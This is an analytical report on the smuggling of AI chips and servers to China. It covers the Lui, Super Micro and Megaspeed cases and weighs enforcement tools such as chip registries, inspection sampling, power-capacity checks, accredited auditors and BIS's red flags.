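Smugglers sometimes describe the goods accurately and lie only about the customer. On 1 October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles. The Justice Department charged him with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui bought servers from American manufacturers, gave the manufacturers false documents naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and had freight companies send the machines on to China. Two Malaysian shipping companies allegedly paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026).

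The indictment describes one order in detail. In January 2024 Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers with H100 chips for $7.6 million, and they travelled from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* reported that the packing list showed controlled chips. Shipping them to Malaysia did not require a licence, and a customs officer who compared the crates' contents with the list would have found no discrepancy. In March, two and a half years before the indictment, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 servers had gone on to China.

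Hsu's first two orders relied on the same kind of lie about the end user. Relabelling also disguised the goods, but it required a warehouse crew and a chat with 20 to 30 people, any of whom could talk to the authorities. Under the rule that BIS announced in November 2026, a shipment like Lui's would need a licence unless the Malaysian buyer had its headquarters in the United States. That would give officials a reason to examine the buyer before the servers left, but it would not help them detect goods relabelled as "adapters" and shipped without a licence application.

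### Shipments that never reach an American port

Both cases began with hardware in the United States, but servers that go straight from Taiwan to Southeast Asia pass through no American port, so nobody files an American export declaration for them. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* reported that Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia makes for AI, to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024. American law still covers many of these sales through the foreign direct product rules, but Taiwan and Malaysia hold the customs records. BIS depends on the companies involved and on cooperation from governments along the route, some of which now require their own permits.

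Outside researchers can buy or search shipment records from some of these countries. C4ADS combined such data with Chinese procurement documents and company registers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the C4ADS trade analysis covered transactions from 2022 to 2025 and looked for A100s, H100s and AD102-series chips. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, routed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Two Hong Kong importers, Profit New Limited and ELB International Limited, were the main recipients.

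An earlier search of trade data also points to one of these companies. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) found six shipments worth $642,060, including two in which a Vietnamese firm sent a total of 24 A100s to ELB. The agreement between the two analyses would be stronger evidence if either had included an inspection of the goods, but it gives an investigator a company to start with.

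Profit New traded $8.7 million worth of chips on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls. If the $13.4 million total includes that day's trade, the trade makes up almost two-thirds of it, and the "consistent pattern" that C4ADS describes depends heavily on one buyer. Some valuable shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost, and others had suspiciously round values. The route alone proves little, because Vietnam has chip-testing facilities and a company may have a legitimate reason to send chips there.

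The search counted only chips that the records named explicitly, so it would have missed every Sandkyan "adapter". C4ADS states that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. At around $37,000 a chip, the $13.4 million total would buy about 360 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. Lui's alleged order of 27 servers was worth more than half as much as all 50 shipments together. Trade data can therefore help find careless importers, but it is nearly useless for measuring how much smuggling there is. Comparing whole countries' statistics, as Epoch AI did with Malaysia and China, can catch larger flows but does not identify the sender.

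Chinese purchase records have a similar weakness. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes universities that bought restricted chips as part of large orders covering many products and vendors, often through regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia hardware.

### Trackers in the boxes

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI chips they considered at high risk of diversion. According to its sources, agents hid some trackers in the packaging and others inside the servers.

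A tracker works even if all the paperwork is false, and it can lead agents to a warehouse or dealer they had not heard of. But agents must first pick the right shipment and get access to it, which is hard if the goods never enter the United States. A tracker in the packaging also stops being useful once someone throws the packaging away, and crews like the one in New Jersey open every box. Reuters' sources said Chinese dealers had learned to search diverted servers for trackers. Trackers suit an investigation that already has a suspect, but they would be a poor way to follow hundreds of thousands of chips.

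### What a chip registry would need

Some researchers have proposed a registry that lists the holder and location of every controlled chip. It would link each chip to all of its owners, which customs records don't do.

The link is only as reliable as the chip's identifier. A printed serial number is easy to cover, and in the Super Micro case prosecutors allege that people moved serial-number stickers from one server to another before an inspection. AI chips also have electronic identifying numbers that software can read while the chips are running. A registry could pair that number with the printed one, so that a mismatch would expose a swapped label, but somebody would have to switch the chip on, which a customs officer with a sealed pallet cannot do. A stronger version would have the chip prove its identity with a secret key, a technique known as attestation. The registry would also need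 to list individual chips, not just servers.

Each handover would then need a prompt report, ideally from both the seller and the buyer. Hao Global would have appeared as the holder of hundreds of chips with no data centre to put them in. It could have lied. The group that Fox describes drafted end-user forms that listed the H200s as stock for maintenance in the United States. But a false registry entry would still place a particular chip at a particular address on a particular date, and an inspector could check it. Anyone who later changed their story would have to contradict their own earlier reports. If a chip then turned up in China, or was missing at an inspection, the last registered holder would have to explain why.

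BIS is the obvious choice to keep the registry because it already handles licences and can punish false reports. But its budget is small, and foreign companies may not want to report their equipment to an American enforcement agency. Nvidia and the server makers know much more about the hardware, and they already record serial numbers for warranties and repairs. However, they have a conflict of interest, because the registry would expose their own bad sales. An independent body with BIS oversight might work better, but it would need legal authority to demand reports from resellers abroad.

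The largest objection to a full registry is that it would expose commercial secrets. It would show how much computing power each AI company owns, where the hardware is and when the company is expanding, as well as who resellers' customers and suppliers are. Anyone who stole the database would have a list of valuable hardware with addresses, and a foreign intelligence service would learn a good deal about American data centres.

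Limits on who can see the registry's records could reduce that drawback. US law already makes export declarations confidential, and a registry could adopt the same protection. A reseller considering a second-hand server could submit its number and learn only whether the seller was the registered holder. BIS could see a chip's full history during an investigation, while a foreign government could see only entries for its own territory. The registry could log each search so that auditors could look for misuse. Companies would still have to trust the registry's operator to prevent leaks, and a large cloud company that keeps its chips until they are obsolete would gain little in return.

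A registry limited to chips that pass through distributors and resellers would avoid some of this exposure and cover the route that Hsu used. It would miss large buyers that act as fronts, and it would start out incomplete because millions of controlled chips are already in service, according to Nvidia's response to the Texas arrests, reported in Axios' *DOJ* (2025). Owners could register those chips too, but owners with something to hide would be the least likely to do so.

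## The Super Micro case: dummy servers and on-site inspection

An entry in a chip registry would be of little use unless someone could visit the address and check that the chips were there. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men with diverting servers made by Super Micro, a Californian manufacturer, to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that the buyer's warehouses held thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas meant to fool inspectors.

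### The sales

Two of the accused worked for Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed the Taiwan office. The third, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, called Company-1 in court papers, to order servers as if for the firm's own use.

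Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, which nobody involved had a licence to do.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers assembled in the United States ended up in China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they give a figure. They do not claim that every server Company-1 bought went there.

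The indictment does not name Company-1, but press reports have identified it as OBON Corp., a Bangkok company. HeadTopics' *Thai-based OBON Corp. Suspected of Smuggling Super Micro Servers to China* describes OBON as a key company behind Thailand's national AI effort. OBON's chief executive denies any involvement in smuggling. OBON had said publicly in May 2024 that it would install Super Micro's machines for Siam AI Cloud, a company that Nvidia afterwards accepted as an official cloud partner. If OBON is Company-1, a seller checking public evidence of its business would have found a real project that needed AI servers.

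The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculated that the front company supplied one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025. As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the indictment, which alleges that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly helped Company-1 manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

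### Two inspections

The dummies allegedly served in two inspections, one by the manufacturer and one by the government.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Super Micro's compliance team | Officials of the US Commerce Department |
| Purpose | The company's own audit of a customer | Post-shipment verification |
| Place | A warehouse rented by Company-1 | A warehouse rented by Company-1 |
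| What the inspectors allegedly saw | Dummies in place of servers already sent to China | Some of the same dummies, with fresh labels, in Super Micro's boxes |

EconoTimes reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August, so the number comes from the company's audit, not the government's visit. One auditor was allegedly away from his post and staying with the buyer. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* quotes prosecutors as saying he was "offsite, entertaining himself" when he should have been at an inspection.

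On 18 December, the day before the government's visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unpacking dummy servers. They used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and the dummies, then repacked the dummies. Warm air softens the glue, so a sticker comes off whole and can be reused. If the stickers came from the diverted machines, their numbers would have matched Super Micro's sales records. EconoTimes reports that Sun allegedly answered the officials' questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

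The August audit is better evidence than the December staging that an inspection can fail, because the company recorded a count of machines that allegedly were not there. The Department of Justice describes the staging only as an attempt to pass and does not claim that it fooled the officials. Prosecutors unsealed the charges three months after the staging.

### Where each defendant stands

Sun first pleaded not guilty, but on 8 October 2026 he changed his plea in a deal with prosecutors (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). He admitted conspiracy to violate export controls, conspiracy to smuggle, conspiracy to defraud the United States and obstruction of justice. The agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. EconoTimes reports that he is under home detention in New York, and the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

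Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is free on a $5 million bond. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars* gave his trial date as 2 November 2026, but the court postponed it. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, put the new date in March 2027 and explained that Liaw's lawyer had disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro that might matter to the defence. In the most recent report, on 1 December, EconoTimes gave his court date as 3 May 2027. Prosecutors have not proved the charges against him, and Sun's guilty plea does not establish what Liaw knew.

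Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan, and they regard him as a fugitive.

Super Micro is not a defendant. Its independent directors ordered an investigation, and Fortune (2026) reported that the law firm and forensic accountants they hired would answer directly to two of those directors. The company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

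### How an end-use check works today

An end-use check is a visit by American officials to a foreign buyer. In a pre-licence check, they look into whether the buyer exists and does what it claims before BIS decides on an application. In a post-shipment verification, they look for the delivered goods and ask about their use. Officers rate the result, and an unfavourable rating can lead BIS to refuse later licences or open an investigation.

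BIS posts only about a dozen export control officers abroad, in cities such as Singapore, Dubai and Hong Kong, and each covers a region. According to the 2025 CNAS report on smuggling, a single officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which Company-1's servers allegedly passed. As in the 1990s, BIS also relies on touring agents and on commercial officers at American embassies.

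Together, these people complete roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year on every kind of controlled item, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Company-1's alleged purchases came to about 13 times BIS's budget of $191 million. The administration's request of $450 million for fiscal year 2027 would more than double that budget, but officers abroad are only one of many things the money would fund.

American officers have no right to enter a building abroad. They need the host government's permission, and it may want to approve each visit or send its own people along. They usually arrange the visit beforehand. If they cannot get in, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List. The company then loses the use of licence exceptions and must sign a statement before it receives other controlled goods. Under a policy from October 2022, BIS starts that process when a host government has blocked a check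 for 60 days, and after another 60 it can begin moving the company to the Entity List. The threat works on companies that want to keep buying American goods, but it also gives a company with something to hide good reason to welcome the inspectors and stage a convincing visit.

Manufacturers also inspect sites themselves. In the Taiwanese case involving 74 smuggled servers, prosecutors' documents describe a rule that staff must make an on-site check when a customer buys more than eight high-end Nvidia servers, according to 24 Канал's *Працівник Nvidia та 8 його спільників контрабандою постачали передові ШІ-сервери до Китаю*, a Ukrainian report that draws on The Guardian. A manufacturer can write access into the sales contract, needs no diplomatic arrangement and knows its own hardware better than any official. But the people who make the visits or act on the findings may be complicit in the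 smuggling. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that the nine people charged in Taiwan include one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro.

In Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), Nvidia called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective" and said it gives diverted systems no service or support. The lack of support must lower the value of a smuggled server, but Chinese buyers allegedly still took $510 million worth in about three weeks, and the arrests came ten months later.

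### How many machines must an inspector see?

An officer who spent ten minutes on each of 2,107 servers would need about 44 eight-hour days. Checking a random sample takes far less time, and the mathematics is simple. Suppose that a share *f* of the machines is missing. One randomly chosen check finds a machine present with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* checks all find the machine present is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

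1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a tenth of the machines are missing, 29 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing machine. If only one in a hundred is missing, the inspector needs 299 checks for the same chance. Dividing three by the missing share gives the approximate number of checks needed. At ten minutes each, 29 checks fit into an afternoon and 299 take about six days.

The formula treats each check as an independent draw from a very large stock. An inspector who never checks the same machine twice needs slightly fewer checks. If 21 of the 2,107 listed servers were missing, about 280 checks would be enough.

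A sample that works for 2,000 servers works almost as well for 20,000, which helps a small agency. Smuggling on a profitable scale also leaves a large share of the servers missing. A buyer who diverted one per cent of 2,107 servers would have about 170 chips to sell, and most smugglers who set up a front company will want to sell far more. In the Super Micro case, the share missing from the warehouse was allegedly close to 100 per cent, so a single good check would very probably have been enough.

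The formula holds only if the inspector recognises every gap they see. If a check exposes a dummy with probability *d*, the chance of finding at least one gap falls to 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*.

| Share of machines missing | Chance that a check exposes a dummy | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 29 |
| 10% | 50% | 59 |
| 10% | 10% | 299 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 |
| Any | 0% | No number is enough |

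The bottom row applies if smugglers have moved the serial-number stickers and the inspector accepts them as proof. The August audit recorded 2,107 machines, but if the team relied on labels, counting all of them revealed no more than counting one. Even the middle rows are optimistic, because they treat each check as independent. Dummies from the same workshop share the same faults, so an inspector whose method misses the first one will probably miss the rest.

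### What a sound check needs

An inspector could expose a replica like the ones described in the indictment by switching it on, because it does not work. This can be difficult in a warehouse, since a server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, several times what an ordinary wall socket supplies. But the inspector only has to run one machine at a time, and can require the buyer to provide a suitable power supply. Opening the case is easier, though a careful forger might fill it with convincing scrap.

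If inspectors required machines to run, smugglers could put the stickers of diverted servers on older or weaker machines that work. The inspector therefore needs to read the identity from the chips and compare it with the manufacturer's sales records. Ordinary software on the server can report a chip's electronic serial number, but the buyer controls that software and could make it report any number. Attestation prevents this if the inspector supplies a fresh random number for the chip to sign, so that the buyer cannot replay an old answer. The inspector should also unplug the network cable, because otherwise a chip in Shenzhen could sign on behalf of a server in Bangkok.

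The inspector has to choose which machines to check. If a buyer kept 29 real servers by the door and led visitors to them, the inspector would find none missing, however many of those 29 were checked. The safest procedure is to draw serial numbers at random from the seller's delivery records before the visit and ask to see those machines. If the buyer says some are at another site, the inspector can ask to see them there the same day, which prevents the buyer from showing one set of machines twice.

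Short notice helps, but it might not have been enough in this case. The relabelling in December happened the day before the visit, so the people in the warehouse evidently knew that someone was coming. Without warning, they could not have changed the stickers. But the dummies had been ready since at least August, and an unannounced inspector who only counted boxes would have counted them as servers. Short notice is also the hardest condition for BIS to obtain because it depends on the host government, though manufacturers could get it by contract.

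Even a perfect inspection establishes only what is on site that day. The buyer can ship the machines out a week later, so the inspector has to come back or rely on some continuous signal from the chips.

### Could the buyer have run what it bought?

Some of the best evidence about a buyer doesn't require a site visit. AI servers use a lot of electricity, so a company that orders them needs a building with enough power to run them. The published sales figures are enough to roughly compare the power Company-1's servers would need with the power available in its buildings.

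We can roughly estimate the number of servers from their price. The 27 H100 servers that Greg Lui allegedly ordered in early 2024 cost about $281,000 each, and at that price $2.5 billion buys about 8,900. Newer B200 servers cost roughly $353,000 for eight chips, based on Epoch AI's prices for the Super Micro servers, so the same amount would buy about 7,100. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip machines at up to 10.2 kilowatts for the H100 and about 14.3 for the B200.

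| Basis of the estimate | Servers | Power for the servers alone |
|---|---|---|
| All H100 servers, at the price in the Lui case | about 8,900 | about 91 megawatts |
| All B200 servers, at Epoch AI's prices | about 7,100 | about 101 megawatts |

Cooling and electrical losses might raise the total to between 110 and 140 megawatts. This can be checked against a figure from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who in October 2026 put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $50 billion, including land, buildings, power and computing equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. At that rate, $2.5 billion would pay for a complete 50-megawatt site. Company-1 allegedly spent the whole sum on servers, so it would have needed well over 50 megawatts.

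Servers worth $510 million allegedly went to China in about three weeks. That would be between 1,400 and 1,800 servers, needing around 20 megawatts of power. The 2,107 servers in the August audit would be at most about 30% of everything Company-1 had bought. A seller could reasonably have asked where the rest were and how much electricity they were using.

A 100-megawatt site is hard to hide or invent because it needs a large grid connection, a substation and rows of cooling equipment, which show up in the power company's records and in satellite images. The indictment does not give Company-1's real capacity, but the alleged false leases imply that it fell short. They also suggest that Super Micro's compliance staff did ask about capacity and accepted a document as the answer. A call to the landlord or the power company might have exposed a forged lease, provided that the caller did not get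 the phone number from the customer.

Nvidia responds that a start-up's plan to grow is not a red flag, and this argument has some merit. New cloud companies order chips before their buildings are ready because chips can be scarce and slow to arrive, so a rule that blocked every such order would punish honest firms. Equipment in boxes is not suspicious in itself either. Asianet Newsable reports that setting up AI hardware at a prepared site takes about six months, so servers delivered in May could have been in a warehouse in August for innocent reasons.

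The same explanation would have been much weaker by 18 December, when servers delivered in mid-May would have been idle for seven months. Huang estimates that a one-gigawatt site earns about $40 billion a year. At that rate, 20 megawatts of servers would have earned roughly $470 million in seven months, nearly as much as they had cost. His estimate may be generous, especially for older chips, because he was promoting a product that shortens such delays. But even at a quarter of his figure, a real cloud company would have had a strong reason to plug the machines in sooner.

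A growth plan explains why a customer wants so many servers, but the seller still has to ask where they will run. A firm that plans to grow should be able to show a signed power contract or a building under construction. If it can't, the seller can deliver in stages as each data hall gets power. This would delay an honest start-up only a little, since it could not use the servers any sooner, but it would lose its place in the queue if the supplier's stock ran out. A smuggler would have to build a data centre to get more than the first batch.

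Such a test would miss small buyers, who can plausibly fit the few dozen servers they order into rented racks. It would also miss a company with a large, genuine data centre, which can pass easily and still divert part of each delivery. CNAS modelled the bulk route into China this way.

### Private auditors

BIS will not have enough officers to visit every large buyer, even with the budget it has requested. Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, have proposed that BIS set an auditing standard and accredit private export auditors to do much of the checking.

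Private firms can hire faster than a federal agency, and they already inspect factories, ships and company accounts around the world. Sales contracts could give them the right to enter, so the United States would not have to negotiate each visit with another government. The cost would also be small, since a $1 million audit would have added 0.04 per cent to the cost of Company-1's alleged purchases.

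The difficulty is that the manufacturer chooses and pays the auditor. A manufacturer that earns 5% of its revenue from a customer does not want to learn that the customer is a front, and an auditor who keeps reporting fronts may not get the next contract. The buyer wants a clean report even more. The indictment describes a crude version of this problem, in which a sales manager allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and another auditor was staying with the customer he should have been checking. Both men were part of the company's internal process. An outside firm would have a reputation to protect, but it would face the same commercial pressure if the exporter could replace it.

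An experiment in another field suggests that how auditors are hired and paid matters a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. In 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues published a trial in which some factories received a randomly assigned auditor, a central fund paid the fee, and other engineers repeated a sample of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

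BIS could copy all three measures. Exporters would pay into a common fund in proportion to their sales of controlled chips, and BIS would assign auditors by lot and send its own officers to recheck a few sites each year. By the same sampling arithmetic, if an auditing firm faked a tenth of its reports, BIS would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one fake by rechecking 29 of them, provided that it got there before the machines could legitimately have moved. A dozen officers could manage that many rechecks.

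A factory that exceeds a pollution limit may face a fine, but chip smuggling is profitable enough to pay for large bribes. Smugglers can bribe an auditor who fills in a form by hand, or the person who reviews it. Bribing an auditor is much less useful if the auditor reads identities from the chips and sends the signed answers straight to BIS, because forging the report would require the chips' secret keys. Randomly assigning auditors makes bribery harder to arrange in advance, but it doesn't prevent smugglers from offering a bribe on the day of the inspection.

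Accreditation could also make sellers feel less responsible for preventing diversion. A manufacturer with a certificate from an approved auditor might argue that it had resolved every red flag, which would make it harder for prosecutors to show that it knew of a high probability of diversion. BIS could prevent this by stating that a clean audit is evidence of care but does not excuse a seller who ignored other warnings, such as a customer with no visible source of electricity.

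## The Megaspeed case: knowing the customer behind the customer

Inspectors can confirm that all of a company's servers are in place without learning who controls the company. This is the problem with Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company and official Nvidia partner that imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia. American authorities suspect it of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies this, and no government had announced charges against it by early December 2026.

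### From a gaming company's subsidiary to Nvidia's largest regional customer

Megaspeed was once part of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, it was registered in Singapore in September 2015 as 7Road International. In March 2023, five months after the first general US chip controls, it changed its name and passed to Huang Le Limited. Thairath, a Thai newspaper summarising a Bloomberg investigation, describes Huang Le Limited as a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, a Hong Kong resident also known as Alice Huang. She is not related to Nvidia's chief executive. In November 2023 Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company owned by Tan Yong Pong, became Megaspeed's sole owner. Tan, a Singaporean, now runs Megaspeed. Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner four days after the sale.

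Malaysian and Indonesian customs data show that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 chips, between its founding and November 2025. That is almost twice the value of what Company-1 allegedly bought from Super Micro. More than half of the chips were Blackwells, which succeeded the H100 and H200 and have never been legal to ship to China without a licence.

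### Smuggling and renting

Reports about Megaspeed often conflate two activities with very different legal status. Moving a Blackwell server from Malaysia to Shanghai without a licence breaks US law. Leaving it in Malaysia and renting it to a Chinese company over the network was largely lawful until November 2026, when BIS issued a rule requiring data centres to identify their customers. Even before that rule, a seller needed a licence if it knew that the chips would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, a Vietnamese summary of New York Times reporting, adds that the shipments to Southeast Asia might themselves have been illegal if Megaspeed made them on behalf of a Chinese company.

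The evidence that Megaspeed had Chinese customers is fairly strong. Thairath's summary names Alibaba as a client. When BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, it also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns and that had a financial arrangement with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. But Chinese customers are common in the region. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Having a Chinese client is therefore weak evidence that Megaspeed moved any chips to China.

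The evidence of smuggling centres on the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre in Shanghai. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes loan documents in which Chinese companies offered restricted Nvidia hardware at the site as collateral. One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips for a loan of 96 million yuan. Another, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed a Blackwell server and 32 servers with H200 chips. In May 2025 Kezhan also received $11 million worth of goods by air from Malaysia. The customs document listed them as "storage chassis", but the tariff code was for computing servers. Each unit was priced at $264,108, which implies a shipment of about 42 and is close to the $281,000 that Greg Lui allegedly paid for each of his H100 servers.

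The site has ties to Megaspeed. Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, though it calls the relationship limited and ordinary. In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a picture of the Shanghai project to illustrate its largest data centre. But Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware there. Assuming eight chips per server, the rack and the 32 servers would hold a few hundred chips, compared with the 136,000 that Megaspeed imported. The filings are convincing evidence that restricted chips reached a site with ties to Megaspeed, but they do not show whose chips they were.

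### Two investigations and a disputed halt

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department summarised in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singapore police visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

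Singapore started its own investigation in February 2025, before it knew of American interest in the company. In The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, the home affairs ministry says several companies bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the declarations. They needed records from the servers' countries of origin and final destination, and the ministry says Super Micro, a supplier, gave only "limited cooperation". In February 2026 police concluded they had too little evidence against Alice Huang. They warned her for playing down her role in Megaspeed and barred her from returning. Megaspeed has said the Singapore investigation ended without action against it, but the ministry says police are still investigating the company and six other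 people.

BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex and three other firms to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. BIS can make that judgement without proving a violation.

Deliveries to Megaspeed continued after Nvidia's halt of June 2025. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation, found shipping records for more than $800 million worth of equipment containing Nvidia chips that reached Megaspeed in the following months. Most of it may have arrived in November 2025, when Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of the newest Blackwells, worth $787 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, another Bloomberg report.

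Nvidia may have sold some of these goods to server makers and distributors before the block, since most of its sales go through them. The block also works only if those partners apply it. Chris McGuire, a China technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether the block covered the subsidiaries Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). The date of the block is also uncertain. In November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it had to cut off Megaspeed and was told no. Nvidia would have had little reason to mention this if it had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June.

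### What a seller should ask

A know-your-customer check begins with identity and ownership. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises sellers to get a new customer's business licence, check whether the company was founded after October 2022, and trace its owners up to the ultimate parent. Tracing the parent matters most, because if its headquarters are in China, the chips need an export licence wherever they go.

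The seller then asks where the customer will install the chips and what it will do with them. BIS suggests getting a written statement from the data centre that the customer may operate there and that the building has enough power, cooling and space. It recommends checking the statement through a visit or an independent auditor, and looking more closely at sites of 10 megawatts or more. The customer should state whether it will use the chips itself, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power. A reseller should name the next buyer. The customer should also promise in writing to follow US export rules and to pass the same terms on to anyone who buys from it.

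A careful seller also asks where the money comes from, a check that the May 2025 guidance leaves out. The case of the 74 servers allegedly smuggled from Taiwan shows why this check matters. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, a trading firm called Flying Tiger ordered 130 servers through an established, publicly listed distributor, so Super Micro never examined the source of the firm's money.

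Megaspeed's accounts raise the same question. The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal* reports that its assets rose from $32.9 million to $2.98 billion in 2024, while its liabilities rose from $22.9 million to nearly $3 billion. The company began the year with about $10 million of its own and paid for almost all its growth with other people's money. Its revenue that year was $294 million. Young cloud companies often borrow heavily against their chips, so the debt alone is not suspicious. But if a Chinese customer had advanced the money for the servers, that customer might be the real buyer. Sellers in 2024 could not have seen the year's final accounts, but they could have asked who was financing the orders.

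Senator Elizabeth Warren reminded Nvidia in a June 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that a red flag left unexplained can count as knowledge of a violation. She also cited BIS guidance that deliberately avoiding bad news can increase the penalty.

### The red flags of May 2025

BIS published its list of eleven red flags for advanced chips on 13 May 2025. Megaspeed had already bought a great deal by then, and only BIS's older, more general warnings applied to those sales. Megaspeed's imports continued until at least November 2025, so sellers had the new list for the later deliveries.

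| | Red flag, shortened | Did it apply to Megaspeed? | Could a seller see it before the sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | Very probably, as the cloud business dates from 2023 | Yes, from sales records |
| 2 | Customer received some before then and many more since | Only if 7Road International had bought such chips | Yes, from the same records |
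| 3 | Large order, but only a home address | No sign of this | – |
| 4 | Little online presence, or conflicting versions of the website | Partly: a Chinese company used the same branding | Possibly, through a search in Chinese |
| 5 | Unknown installation site or parent's headquarters | Disputed: the parent was Singaporean on paper | Partly, from the company's former name and owner |
| 6 | Recipient in an unrelated trade, such as freight | No sign of this | – |
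| 7 | Address shared with a blacklisted party | No sign of this | – |
| 8 | End user's address is not its own working premises | Possibly: reporters found its office inactive | Yes, by visiting |
| 9 | Buyer in a country that needs a licence | No, not until November 2026 | – |
| 10 | Data centre cannot show that it can run the chips | Probably, for part of the stock | Yes, by comparing orders with capacity |
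| 11 | Cloud company cannot confirm that it has no Chinese users | Yes, if Alibaba was a client | Yes, by asking |

The first and eleventh flags were the easiest to find, but they also apply to many honest companies. Any new cloud company raises the first, and a large share of Malaysia's data centres would raise the eleventh. Having a Chinese user also did not bar the sale unless the seller knew of a forbidden use.

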